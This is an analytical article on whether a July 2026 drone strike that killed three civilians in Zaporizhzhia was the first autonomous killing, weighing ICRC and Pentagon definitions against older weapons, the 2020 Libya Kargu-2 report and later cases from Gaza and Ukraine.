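# The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026 and the claim that it was the first documented autonomous killing of civilians

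## What counts as an autonomous killing, and the older weapons that may already fit

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian attack drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators had concluded that an onboard computer picked the drone's final target with no pilot involved. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called it the first documented instance of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Other events, including a drone attack in Libya in 2020 and a Ukrainian test in 2024, could also count as the first autonomous attack, depending on how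 "autonomous weapon" is defined.

### Two definitions

Governments have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service. Most of the debate draws on two definitions.

One definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its August 2021 statement to an international meeting on autonomous weapons appears in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The ICRC described weapons that, after someone activates them, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It said that something in the surroundings triggers the weapon by matching a target profile, a general description of a type of target. A profile can be as simple as a weight on a plate or as specific as the shape of a propane tank. The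 user therefore does not choose the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon applies force.

The other wording comes from the U.S. Department of Defense, which has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and reissued it in 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is instead meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

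Under both wordings, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the part a person plays in choosing the target, so a simple device can qualify even if a very advanced one does not. A weapon under human supervision is still autonomous if it fires unless someone stops it.

The Pentagon's test is whether a weapon *can* select targets alone, and a system with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the same senior approval as any other autonomous weapon. The ICRC instead described what a weapon does once someone has switched it on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. The Altius is plausibly an autonomous weapon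 based on its capability, but an attack in which the operator makes that decision is not an autonomous one.

The definitions also differ in scope. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive and treats many homing munitions as semi-autonomous, while the ICRC makes neither exception. The ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. That description is the better guide to who or what killed three people at a gas station, because what the weapon did in the attack matters more than what it was capable of doing.

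Some related terms describe how much control a person keeps over an attack. A human is "in the loop" when a person must choose or confirm the target before the weapon strikes. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon can proceed without approval but a person watches and can intervene. Last-mile guidance is software that steers a drone through the final stretch to a target a pilot has already chosen, which is useful where jamming cuts the radio link. The Pentagon counts such guidance as semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, this final lock-on was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in either side's drones. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, similarly describes much partial autonomy in Ukraine's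 forces, with people still overseeing the decision to engage.

In preprogrammed flight, a drone flies to coordinates or along a route that someone set before launch, and doesn't choose a target on the way. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target, with or without a pilot. The term describes how the drone flies and doesn't specify who or what picks the target. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told the technology site The Verge in 2021 that some people nevertheless use "loitering munition" and "lethal autonomous weapon" as synonyms.

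### One gas station, four drones

Suppose a unit wants to set fire to a gas station and can choose among four drones with the same airframe and explosive charge.

With a piloted drone, a person watching the video chooses the station, the propane tank and the moment to fly into it, and can turn away if a family car pulls in.

A drone on a preprogrammed flight needs no pilot or radio. A planner takes the station's coordinates from a map and loads them into the drone, which flies there and explodes on arrival. Nothing on board looks for a target, so the planner makes the only choice in the attack, before launch and without seeing who will be at the pumps.

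With last-mile guidance, a pilot flies the drone close enough to see the station and marks one tank on the screen. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the radio link drops. The pilot has chosen which tank to hit, but the software may lose it or drift onto something beside it. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

As with a preprogrammed drone, a planner picks the station and loads a route into a self-targeting drone. But the self-targeting drone also carries software trained to recognise propane tanks. Near the end of the route, the software compares the camera image with its target profile, selects an object that matches and steers the drone into it. People choose the place and the kind of object, while the software selects the specific object and the moment of the strike. Nobody is watching who could correct it if it mistakes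 a water boiler for a propane tank. Investigators believe the drone of 6 July worked this way.

It is hard for someone on the ground to tell a preprogrammed drone from one that selects its own target, because the difference is in the software. Neither has a pilot or needs a control signal, and both end in the same explosion. A missing antenna is therefore evidence that the drone had no pilot, but weaker evidence that it selected its own target.

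The example also shows an ambiguity in the American definition. An operator picked the gas station, but it is unclear whether the target was the station, with the drone only refining its aim, or the propane tank. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group", meaning a discrete group such as a particular formation of battle tanks, but not a general class of target. The drone could count as semi-autonomous if its programmers confined it to the propane tanks at this station, which seem to be a discrete group, but not if they let it strike any propane tank it came across.

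Just Security finds the same uncertainty in a military example. A swarm of drones is sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, as members of the group the commander approved. The Pentagon was due to revisit such points, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had given it 90 days to update the directive. The explosion in Zaporizhzhia and the newspaper's report on it both fell within that period.

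The ICRC's wording leaves less room for argument. Under it, the self-targeting drone was autonomous because its user chose neither the specific tank nor the precise moment. Critics can fairly object that the user had already confined the danger to one small site, which left the machine with a narrower choice than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. But if the investigators are right, the machine still made the final selection.

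### Older weapons that choose

A definition broad enough to include the self-targeting drone also takes in weapons much older than the computer vision inside it.

The anti-personnel mine is the clearest example of an older weapon that may already fit. Once a soldier has buried it, its target profile is a certain pressure on a plate, which could come from an enemy soldier the same night or a farmer twenty years later. No one chooses the victim or the time. James Vincent pointed out in The Verge that if a killer robot is a machine that targets combatants without human oversight, a land mine is one. A mine also exactly fits the ICRC's account of autonomous weapons, in which the surroundings trigger the weapon through a target profile, even if one objects that a mine selects nothing because the victim steps on it. The Pentagon avoids the problem by excluding mines from its directive.

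The Landmine Monitor, an annual count by the campaign to ban landmines, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of those whose status it could establish. The total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which are not autonomous weapons, so it overstates the toll of mines alone. Even so, weapons without an operator were clearly killing civilians well before 2026.

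Homing torpedoes are harder to classify. In 1943 the German navy introduced one that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Submarine crews fired it at convoy escorts, and that September it sank the Canadian destroyer St. Croix, only one of whose crew survived the battle. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, describes munitions of this general kind as having "a degree of self-governance" once a person has fired them. The Pentagon classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous when the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the crew selected. The classification therefore depends on the crew as well as the weapon, and a torpedo that is semi-autonomous when carefully aimed at a lone warship is arguably autonomous when carelessly fired into a crowded strait.

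The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars, has a stronger claim to being an autonomous weapon. A crew launches it towards an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for radar emissions. When it detects them, it dives on the source. As with the self-targeting drone at the gas station, the crew chooses the area and the type of target, and the weapon selects the specific target. The manufacturer has called the Harpy an autonomous weapon, and Just Security says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

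People who resist that conclusion usually call such weapons "automated" and reserve "autonomous" for more capable weapons. In their view, an automated weapon follows a fixed rule, such as "dive on this kind of radar signal", while an autonomous one interprets a scene and makes a choice its designers could not have written down in advance. The distinction is reasonable, but neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon makes it, and McDonald observed that the line between the two words has shifted over the decades.

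The meaning of "autonomous" can also shift between two statements by one expert. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, Bondar and her co-author Matt Mande wrote that no one had yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although they thought Russia had come closest. They meant a machine that is given a goal and works out everything else, including the route, navigation without satellites, the search for a target and how to strike it. A drone that follows a preloaded route to a gas station and picks out a tank falls well short of that, but it can still pass the Pentagon's test, which concerns only selecting and engaging targets. Bondar could therefore call the July deaths a first for an autonomous system without contradicting her paper, but only because the word had a different meaning in each statement.

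### Patriot, Vincennes and the person at the console

Air defence adds a complication, because in these systems people and machines share the decision.

The US Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors without waiting for its crew. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, one Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

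The Tornado crew were shot down with a human in the loop, in that people at a console went along with the machine. This was a human decision if the test is whether a person approved the shot, but not if the test is where the judgement came from, because that was the software. The Pentagon's current directive treats supervised autonomous defences as fairly ordinary. It waives senior review for those that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects, not people.

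The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 often comes up in the same discussions, but it was a human decision on every definition. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system can fire on its own in one of its modes, but the crew were not relying on that mode. They mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some of them reported it descending towards the ship while the system's own data showed it climbing. The captain gave the order to fire, a decision the data did not support.

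### Why a "first" needs a narrower class

If "autonomous" is defined broadly, the claim that the first autonomous killing of civilians took place in July 2026 is false, because mines had been killing civilians for generations. The Pentagon's narrower definition leaves fewer earlier cases, since it excludes mines and counts most homing munitions as semi-autonomous, and the people killed in the Patriot incidents were military airmen. But it still covers the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, and doesn't distinguish the Zaporizhzhia drone from it.

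The Zaporizhzhia drone differs from older weapons in how it is said to have recognised its target. The claim that the strike was a first makes sense only for weapons that recognise targets by trained machine vision. Engineers show such software many labelled images, and it adjusts itself until it can sort new ones, instead of following a rule that an engineer wrote out. The resulting target profile is a statistical pattern that may fit things its makers never intended.

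There are sound reasons to treat camera-guided weapons as a separate class. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a radar-hunting weapon is unlikely to target a child walking down the street, because the child does not carry a high-powered radar. A camera-guided weapon might mistake the child for a soldier. Kallenborn cited a study in which changing a single pixel was enough to change a vision system's output, and said that nobody knew how often such errors occur in real use. The ICRC warned in 2021 that machine learning makes it even harder for users to foresee and limit what their weapons will do. Vision also widens the choice of targets from radars to anything with a recognizable appearance, including the fuel tanks, cars and people of an ordinary city.

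However, the narrower class comes from neither definition. Both depend on what the human does, and a human no more chooses the person killed by a mine than the person killed by a vision-guided drone. Calling the July deaths a first therefore means that they were the first civilian killings involving one particular kind of sensor and software. It should not suggest that a machine had never before determined who would die.

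### Five questions to put to every case

Even within that class, reports of autonomous attacks differ enormously in what they establish. Five questions separate them.

1. **Could the weapon choose its target alone?** This removes piloted drones, drones on preprogrammed flights and drones with last-mile guidance, all of which can kill without ever selecting a target. Code and hardware from wreckage are good evidence here. A manufacturer's brochure is weaker, since companies have reasons to exaggerate.

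2. **Did it do so in this attack?** Many weapons can work either way. The Kargu-2, the Turkish quadcopter at the centre of the Libyan case, can be flown by hand or steer itself by machine vision, and Kallenborn remarked that the two uses look exactly alike from outside. The Vincennes had a system that could fire by itself, and its captain made the decision anyway.

3. **Did people die?** Accounts of a weapon's use slide easily into accounts of killing. Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, for instance, but Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. It matters as well whether the dead were soldiers or civilians, because a first for one group need not be a first for the other.

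4. **Can the deaths be tied to that weapon?** Battles are crowded. In Libya, as McDonald pointed out, long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same engagement, which makes it hard to assign any casualty to one system. In Zaporizhzhia the drone flew in a group of about six, so investigators had to connect the three deaths to one aircraft among several.

5. **Can outsiders check the evidence?** A drone that works without a data link may leave no operator's log and no video, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns, and that makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. What evidence survives is often in the hands of one of the warring parties, which has its own interest in how the story comes out.

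The death of a farmer killed by a mine can pass all five tests, because the weapon needs no operator, it worked as designed, the death is certain, and fragments in the crater can identify the cause. Passing them gets harder as weapons become more sophisticated, because the decisive evidence is then in software that the explosion may destroy rather than in the metal.

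## Libya, 2020: what the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2, and what it left out

Five years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia made the news, the press reported that a drone called the Kargu-2 had hunted people on its own in Libya. Almost everything the public knows about its use there comes from two paragraphs of a 548-page report to the UN Security Council, in which a panel of experts documented breaches of an arms embargo and other sanctions.

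### Turkish weapons and the Tripoli offensive

In April 2019 the eastern Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. By the end of the year the ground war had stalled, and Haftar had the advantage in the air, with jets, attack helicopters and armed drones. The Tripoli government had remotely piloted Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, but Haftar's forces could attack them at their airport bases or shoot them down with the Pantsir S-1, a truck-mounted air-defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied.

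Turkey then intervened on a much larger scale, sending frigates, air-defence missiles and military advisers after it signed a military agreement with Tripoli in November 2019. On 27 March 2020 Tripoli's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced a coastal offensive, Operation Peace Storm. His forces regained the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's away from Tripoli by early June. *Turning the Tide* (Pack and Pusztai, 2020) also links the war's abrupt end to the Turkish capabilities that arrived at the start of the year.

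The Security Council had banned arms transfers to Libya in 2011, and a panel of six experts was investigating violations. In the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, dated 8 March 2021, Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues called the embargo "totally ineffective" and listed Turkey's deliveries, including the Kargu-2, among the breaches. The panel discussed the drone's use in a short passage on how the illegal weapons had changed the war, and did not mention autonomous weapons in the opening summary.

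### Paragraphs 63 and 64

The sentence that later made headlines comes near the end of paragraph 63, after an account of the howitzers and rocket launchers used in the offensive. Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues wrote that supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops were "subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles (larger armed drones such as the TB2) "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", for which they gave the Kargu-2 as an example, and by other loitering munitions.

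Because of the "or", the sentence would still be true if piloted TB2s had carried out all of these attacks. A more natural reading is that each kind of weapon carried out some of them, but the panel gave no numbers for either. The word "remotely" also fits a drone with a pilot several kilometres away better than one with no pilot.

The date of the Kargu-2 attack is also uncertain. Press accounts placed it in March 2020, but Serraj only announced the offensive on 27 March. The panel wrote only that the attacks on retreating troops came "subsequently", and Haftar's forces were still retreating in early June.

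The best evidence for autonomy in the UN panel's report is its statement that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators. The panel called this, in effect, a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

That describes how the weapons were set up. The panel did not give an example of a drone attacking in this way, with a place, a date and an account of what it hit. A munition that does not require a data link may still have one. A drone can also operate without a link and still not select its own target, as in preprogrammed flight or last-mile guidance.

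"Fire and forget" describes a missile that steers itself, after launch, to a target somebody has already chosen. Adding "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 looked for its own targets. If the panel meant the word literally, it was describing an autonomous weapon by both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions. But the words "in effect" make it seem more likely that the panel was explaining what the missing data link meant than reporting a separate finding about how the drone picked targets.

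In paragraph 64 the panel wrote that Haftar's retreating units suffered "continual harassment" from combat drones *and* lethal autonomous weapons systems. It had earlier written "or", so it evidently believed that the autonomous weapons had taken part. It still did not indicate which mode they were in.

The same paragraph contains the passage's only mention of casualties, which some readers have misunderstood. The panel wrote that the two kinds of drone together were proving highly effective against the Pantsir air-defence systems. The next sentence begins, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" refers to the Pantsirs, though James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová reprints, took the casualties to be Haftar's forces in general. The phrase "passive electro-optical role" can't describe retreating soldiers, because it means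 that an air-defence system is tracking aircraft by camera with its radar off, which leaves less for jamming to disrupt.

The "casualties" were therefore air-defence vehicles. Some of their crews may well have died, but the panel did not report any such deaths, and it did not say which vehicles the Kargu-2 destroyed and which the TB2 destroyed. In paragraph 65, the panel credited Turkey's "remote air technology" with a decisive part in Haftar's defeat and did not mention autonomy.

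### The sources and annex 30

Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave one footnote for all of these paragraphs, at the head of the passage. In it they listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers (one by Pack and Pusztai), the panel's own analysis and "social media commentary". The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, so a reader cannot tell whether it came from an officer who had prepared the drones for launch or from somebody who had read the manufacturer's website.

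The panel probably got little help from the people under attack. Haftar's Libyan National Army did not answer the panel's letters, and soldiers on the ground could hardly have known whether a drone above them had a pilot.

The panel's reference for the Kargu-2 is annex 30, a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The panel explained that its infographics set out the details and evidence of the major embargo violations. Here the violation was the drone's transfer to Libya, for which the panel held Turkey responsible. The panel said it identified the drone on 27 May 2020, and according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, the experts also noted that the Kargu-2 might have been operational since January, but neither is the date of an attack.

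The physical evidence in the annex helps establish whether the Kargu-2 was in Libya. A photograph of a wreck, however clear, could not have shown how the drone had chosen its target unless someone had also recovered its software or settings. The panel's table of transfers mentions wreckage imagery, with a confidence level above 80 per cent, but that remark appears to refer to the Anka, a much larger Turkish drone.

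The panel gave detailed evidence when its case depended on it. To show that the cargo ship Bana had carried weapons to Tripoli, it mapped the periods when the ship's tracking signal was off and reproduced a receipt for fuel delivered in the port. It also had the crew's photographs of howitzers on board and testimony from three crew members. For the Kargu-2, the panel had to establish that the weapon had come from Turkey in breach of the embargo. The transfer would have been a breach whether a person or a computer chose the targets, which probably explains why the panel spent only one sentence on the claim that a computer chose them and offered no proof.

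The panel also used its terms inconsistently. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system in the narrative but a loitering munition in the table and the annex. The table also uses "loitering munition" for the radar-hunting Harpy, which turned up on the Tripoli government's side too. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the panel meant "lethal autonomous weapons system" as a technical finding about the Kargu-2.

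### What STM advertised and what Turkey said afterwards

The Kargu-2 weighs about seven kilograms, light enough for one soldier to carry, and can fly for about half an hour. Its maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform", which it said let the drone respond to fixed or moving targets such as vehicles and people. According to The Independent, STM described software that classifies objects to select and engage targets, and swarms of up to 20 drones. STM also said the drones could select targets autonomously in a "fire and forget" mode, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*.

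These claims come from STM, which sells the drone. In a promotional film STM released in August 2020, a human operator picked the target and the drone controlled only its final dive (last-mile guidance). STM had not publicly demonstrated a Kargu-2 finding and attacking a target by itself.

After the press took up the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously. Shephard Media covered the denial for the defence trade in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator had to press a button for the drone to attack, and could cancel the attack at any time before the strike. He said, in remarks that EurAsian Times relayed, that autonomy was only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He added that autonomous technologies were advancing fast, "but we are not there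 yet".

İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, gave a different denial, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said, but he insisted that Turkish forces had clear rules about who gave the final order and never engaged a target they could not identify with complete certainty.

*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), published by the news site Al-Monitor, gives another account, from anonymous Turkish military sources. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya more than once. They said the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

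In all three accounts, a person makes the decision to attack. They differ on whether the drone could have attacked without one. Demir said the technology was available, while Güleryüz said it was not ready yet, which is hard to reconcile with his own company's advertising. Both men also had interests to protect, since the panel had accused Turkey of breaking the embargo and Güleryüz was hoping to sell the drone abroad, especially in Asia. Their denials deserve some weight because Turkish officers were advising the Tripoli government's forces and were in a position to know, but nobody supported the denials with flight logs or other evidence that an outsider could examine.

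The Turkish accounts and the panel's could both be true. An operator who approves a strike after the drone has reached the target area needs a working data link, and the panel wrote that the weapons did not require one. But the drones may have had a mode that worked without a link, which their operators did not use or used only as a fallback. Paragraph 63 would then describe the weapon's capabilities accurately but be misleading about how it was used.

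Güleryüz's own description shows that the technical gap may have been small. Software that distinguishes a person from an animal or a vehicle can already match the camera image against a simple target profile. What remains is whether the drone is allowed to dive on a match before anyone presses the button.

### How the story spread

The drones attracted little notice at first. European Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts criticise effectiveness of Libya arms embargo & sanctions* (2021), which announced the report on 24 March, led with the failure of the embargo. The drones drew more attention in late May, when David Hambling in New Scientist and Zachary Kallenborn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote about paragraph 63.

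Both men hedged the main claim. Hambling's headline was that drones "may have" attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time. Kallenborn wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone. The American broadcaster NPR quoted that sentence in a story carried by WRVO (2021). Gizmodo instead quoted his description of the drone's deployment as "a new chapter in autonomous weapons", one in which they fight and kill people.

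Over the following days, press reports began to drop the qualifications, sometimes in one part of an article but not another. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), published on 29 May, opens by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, but the next line begins "If confirmed". It also quotes the panel as writing that a Kargu-2 may have "hunted down and ... engaged" retreating soldiers. The omitted word is "remotely", the hardest one to reconcile with an attack without a pilot. In Aviation Week, Trimble's *UN* presents an attack in autonomous mode as fact in its headline, but only as a possibility in its first sentence.

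Other outlets added a death to the panel's account. Military Africa (2021) reported that the drone had "hunted down" and killed a human target without instructions. The panel had written about convoys, retreating forces and several kinds of weapon, and nothing in paragraph 63 or 64 supports the story of a single drone pursuing a single victim. The NPR article made clear that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths from the autonomous weapons, but Connecticut Public (2021) ran the same text under a headline about a first battlefield killing.

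Reason's *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech* added facial recognition to its account of the Libyan attack. An STM executive had earlier claimed such a feature for the Kargu, but the panel had not mentioned it in describing the fighting. The Observer's *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* said the report had come out "last week", when it was nearly three months old.

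Some coverage was more cautious. The New York Times, which later broke the Zaporizhzhia story, ran the headline *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*. Its article, as copied by News Sniffer, noted that the panel's members were independent experts and that the UN declined to comment. The newsletter item *Deadly Drones Act Alone* has a more dramatic title, but it says that the panel had not specified whether the drones had targeted or killed anyone.

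The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* said the attack, if the report was correct, was "the first documented such incident on a battlefield". Almost the same words were later used about the Zaporizhzhia strike in 2026. "Documented" was too strong a word for the Libyan case, since the only document was the panel's report, and nobody outside the panel had seen its evidence on this point.

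### Kallenborn, McDonald and what the panel could have known

Two of the experts The Verge consulted in June 2021 disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" the use of autonomous targeting. Jack McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 "is open to being used in an autonomous way", but said "we don't necessarily know if it was".

Kallenborn's reading is plausible. The panel had confidential military sources and used the loaded term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" where "drones" would have done. It distinguished those weapons from ordinary combat drones and wrote that they had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator. These choices would be strange if operators had flown every Kargu-2 in Libya by hand.

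But the best reason to doubt the panel's sentence is Kallenborn's own point that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. He meant this as a warning that the first autonomous attack would go unnoticed, but it also means that any informant who only watched the drones, filmed them or picked up the pieces could not have known which mode they were in. The sentence is good evidence only if it came from someone with access to the drones' settings, their control stations or recordings of their radio traffic. The panel's confidential sources may include such a person, but McDonald's reading is safer because the panel did not say so.

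Kallenborn sounded less sure as June went on. He said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the attention mattered even if Libya was not a "particularly spectacular or even clear example of autonomous weapons usage". *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, likewise refers to a "possible use" of such weapons and cautions that the panel had not established that they killed anyone.

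In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, tried to work out what the drones could probably do, but complained of "scant technical detail" in the UN panel's report. It guessed that the Kargu-2 could pick out moving objects in video and might be able to tell people from cars and buildings, but could not prioritize its objectives or take the law into account before striking. The operators had programmed the mission, which UNIDIR counted as a form of human control. It concluded that the drones were probably "not quite killer robots" but not quite dumb weapons either.

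UNIDIR's standard was stricter than those of the ICRC and the Pentagon, neither of which requires an autonomous weapon to plan tactics or understand law. If a soldier had launched a Kargu-2 towards a road, set to dive on the first vehicle it recognised, the drone would have been autonomous under the ICRC's definition, however crude its software. Details of the software therefore matter less than the missing facts, which are what the operators told the drones to do and whether anyone still had to approve the strike.

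### The five questions for Libya

The Kargu-2 could probably choose a target alone, in the limited sense of picking out a vehicle or a person by camera and diving on it. STM advertised this ability, and Demir conceded that the technology existed. It is not certain, because Güleryüz denied it and there has been no public demonstration.

It is unknown whether the Kargu-2 did so in the offensive. The panel described a way of programming the drone, the Turkish sources described operators who made the decision, and neither produced a record of a single attack. It is also hard to infer the answer from whether the drone needed to work without a link. That ability is most useful when the enemy is jamming, but in these paragraphs the panel described jamming only by the Tripoli government's side, which was using the Kargu-2.

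The panel did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2 in either paragraph, though people certainly died in the war for Tripoli. It described the targets as supply convoys and retreating troops. A confirmed killing would therefore most likely have been the first time such a weapon killed combatants, and it would not have established when one first killed civilians.

Even if there were a list of the dead, it would be hard to connect any of them to this drone because other weapons were in use. Both sides were using explosive "kamikaze" drones by April 2020, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Losses Impact Turkey's Fighting in Libya*. A fragment of a loitering munition would therefore not be enough by itself to show even which side had launched it.

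Outsiders can read that the panel reported a Turkish transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya, and what it wrote about the drone's programming, but they cannot check the programming itself. The people who prepared the drones for launch are best placed to know how they were programmed. Anonymous Turkish sources, who may have been among them, said that a human gave the order, and no one else from that group has spoken about it publicly.

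## 2021 to early 2026: claims from Gaza and Ukraine, and the spread of onboard targeting

After Libya, similar claims came from Gaza and then from both sides of the war in Ukraine. The early ones relied mostly on what manufacturers or armies said about their own weapons. Much better evidence was available by 2025, when Ukrainian specialists were taking apart captured Russian drones that carried a computer and software for finding targets. But none of the claims from these years established that a machine had selected a target and killed a civilian. The table applies the five questions to each case.

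| Case | Could it choose its target alone? | Did it do so in this attack? | Did people die? | Can the deaths be tied to it? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli drone swarm, Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Not shown | Yes, in the wider fighting | No | No |
| Russian KUB, Ukraine, 2022 | Probably not | No evidence | Not shown | No | Only photographs of wreckage |
| Russian Lancet, Ukraine, from 2022 | Not shown | No, people chose the targets | Yes | Sometimes | Partly, from strike videos |
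| Ukrainian Saker Scout, 2023 | Yes, according to its maker | Yes, according to its maker | Not shown | No | No |
| Russian V2U, Velykyi Burluk, May 2025 | Probably | Reported but unproven | Unknown | No | The captured drones, but not the attack |
| Russian camera-equipped Shaheds, from 2025 | Disputed | Operators reportedly steered them | No deaths reported from a target the drone chose | No | Partly |

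### Gaza, 2021

In May 2021 the Israeli army used a swarm of small drones during eleven days of fighting with Hamas in Gaza. David Hambling, who had also written about the Kargu-2, reported in New Scientist that the swarm had located, identified and attacked militants, and was thought to be the first used in combat. Israeli newspapers later reported that a paratroop company had flown more than 30 such missions, in which the drones mostly searched for targets that other weapons then struck.

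A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up the work. One person cannot fly a dozen aircraft at once, so a swarm needs a lot of automation, but this can be limited to flying and searching. Software might send each drone over a different street and flag a possible rocket launcher, then leave an officer to decide whether to fire. The Israeli army did not say that it had automated that decision.

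The fighting killed more than 250 people in Gaza, many of them civilians, but no public account appears to link any of those deaths to a target the swarm selected. The reports are much better evidence that this was the first use of a drone swarm in combat than that it was the first autonomous killing.

### Russia's KUB and Lancet

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, photographs from Kyiv showed a crashed KUB, a small loitering munition made by the Russian company ZALA Aero. ZALA had advertised software that could detect and recognise objects in real time. Zachary Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Russia might have used a killer robot.

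As in Libya, the evidence was a wreck and a sales description. The description was ambiguous, because the KUB's makers had said in 2019 that it flew to coordinates entered by an operator or taken from its targeting image. Gregory Allen, then at CSIS, reviewed the claims in May 2022 and concluded that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine.

ZALA's Lancet, a more widely used loitering munition, has killed people, but in the published accounts a person chooses the target. Bondar (2026) described the usual sequence in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*: a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station, people there select one, and the station sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet.

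One Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Bondar found that ZALA sells software with a similar name, IRRA, for civilian drones that look for wildfires and faults in energy infrastructure. She inferred that the military and civilian drones use the same software.

Even this help may be more limited than ZALA suggests. The company credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like that of a drone steered by a person to the end.

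### The Saker Scout

In October 2023 Hambling reported in New Scientist that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets without human help. The drone was the Saker Scout, a quadcopter that carries about three kilograms of explosives. Its Ukrainian maker, Saker, said the software could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and that the drone had already attacked vehicles autonomously on a small scale.

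This claim was stronger than the earlier ones because Saker said its drone's autonomous mode had been used, not only that it existed. If that was true, the drone met both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions almost three years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. But Saker had a product to promote, and it did not publish a record of any particular attack that would show an outsider that nobody had confirmed the target.

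Attacks on military vehicles may well have killed soldiers, though the company did not identify any. A Ukrainian test in 2024, which became public only in June 2026, reportedly did kill soldiers, but neither case involved civilians.

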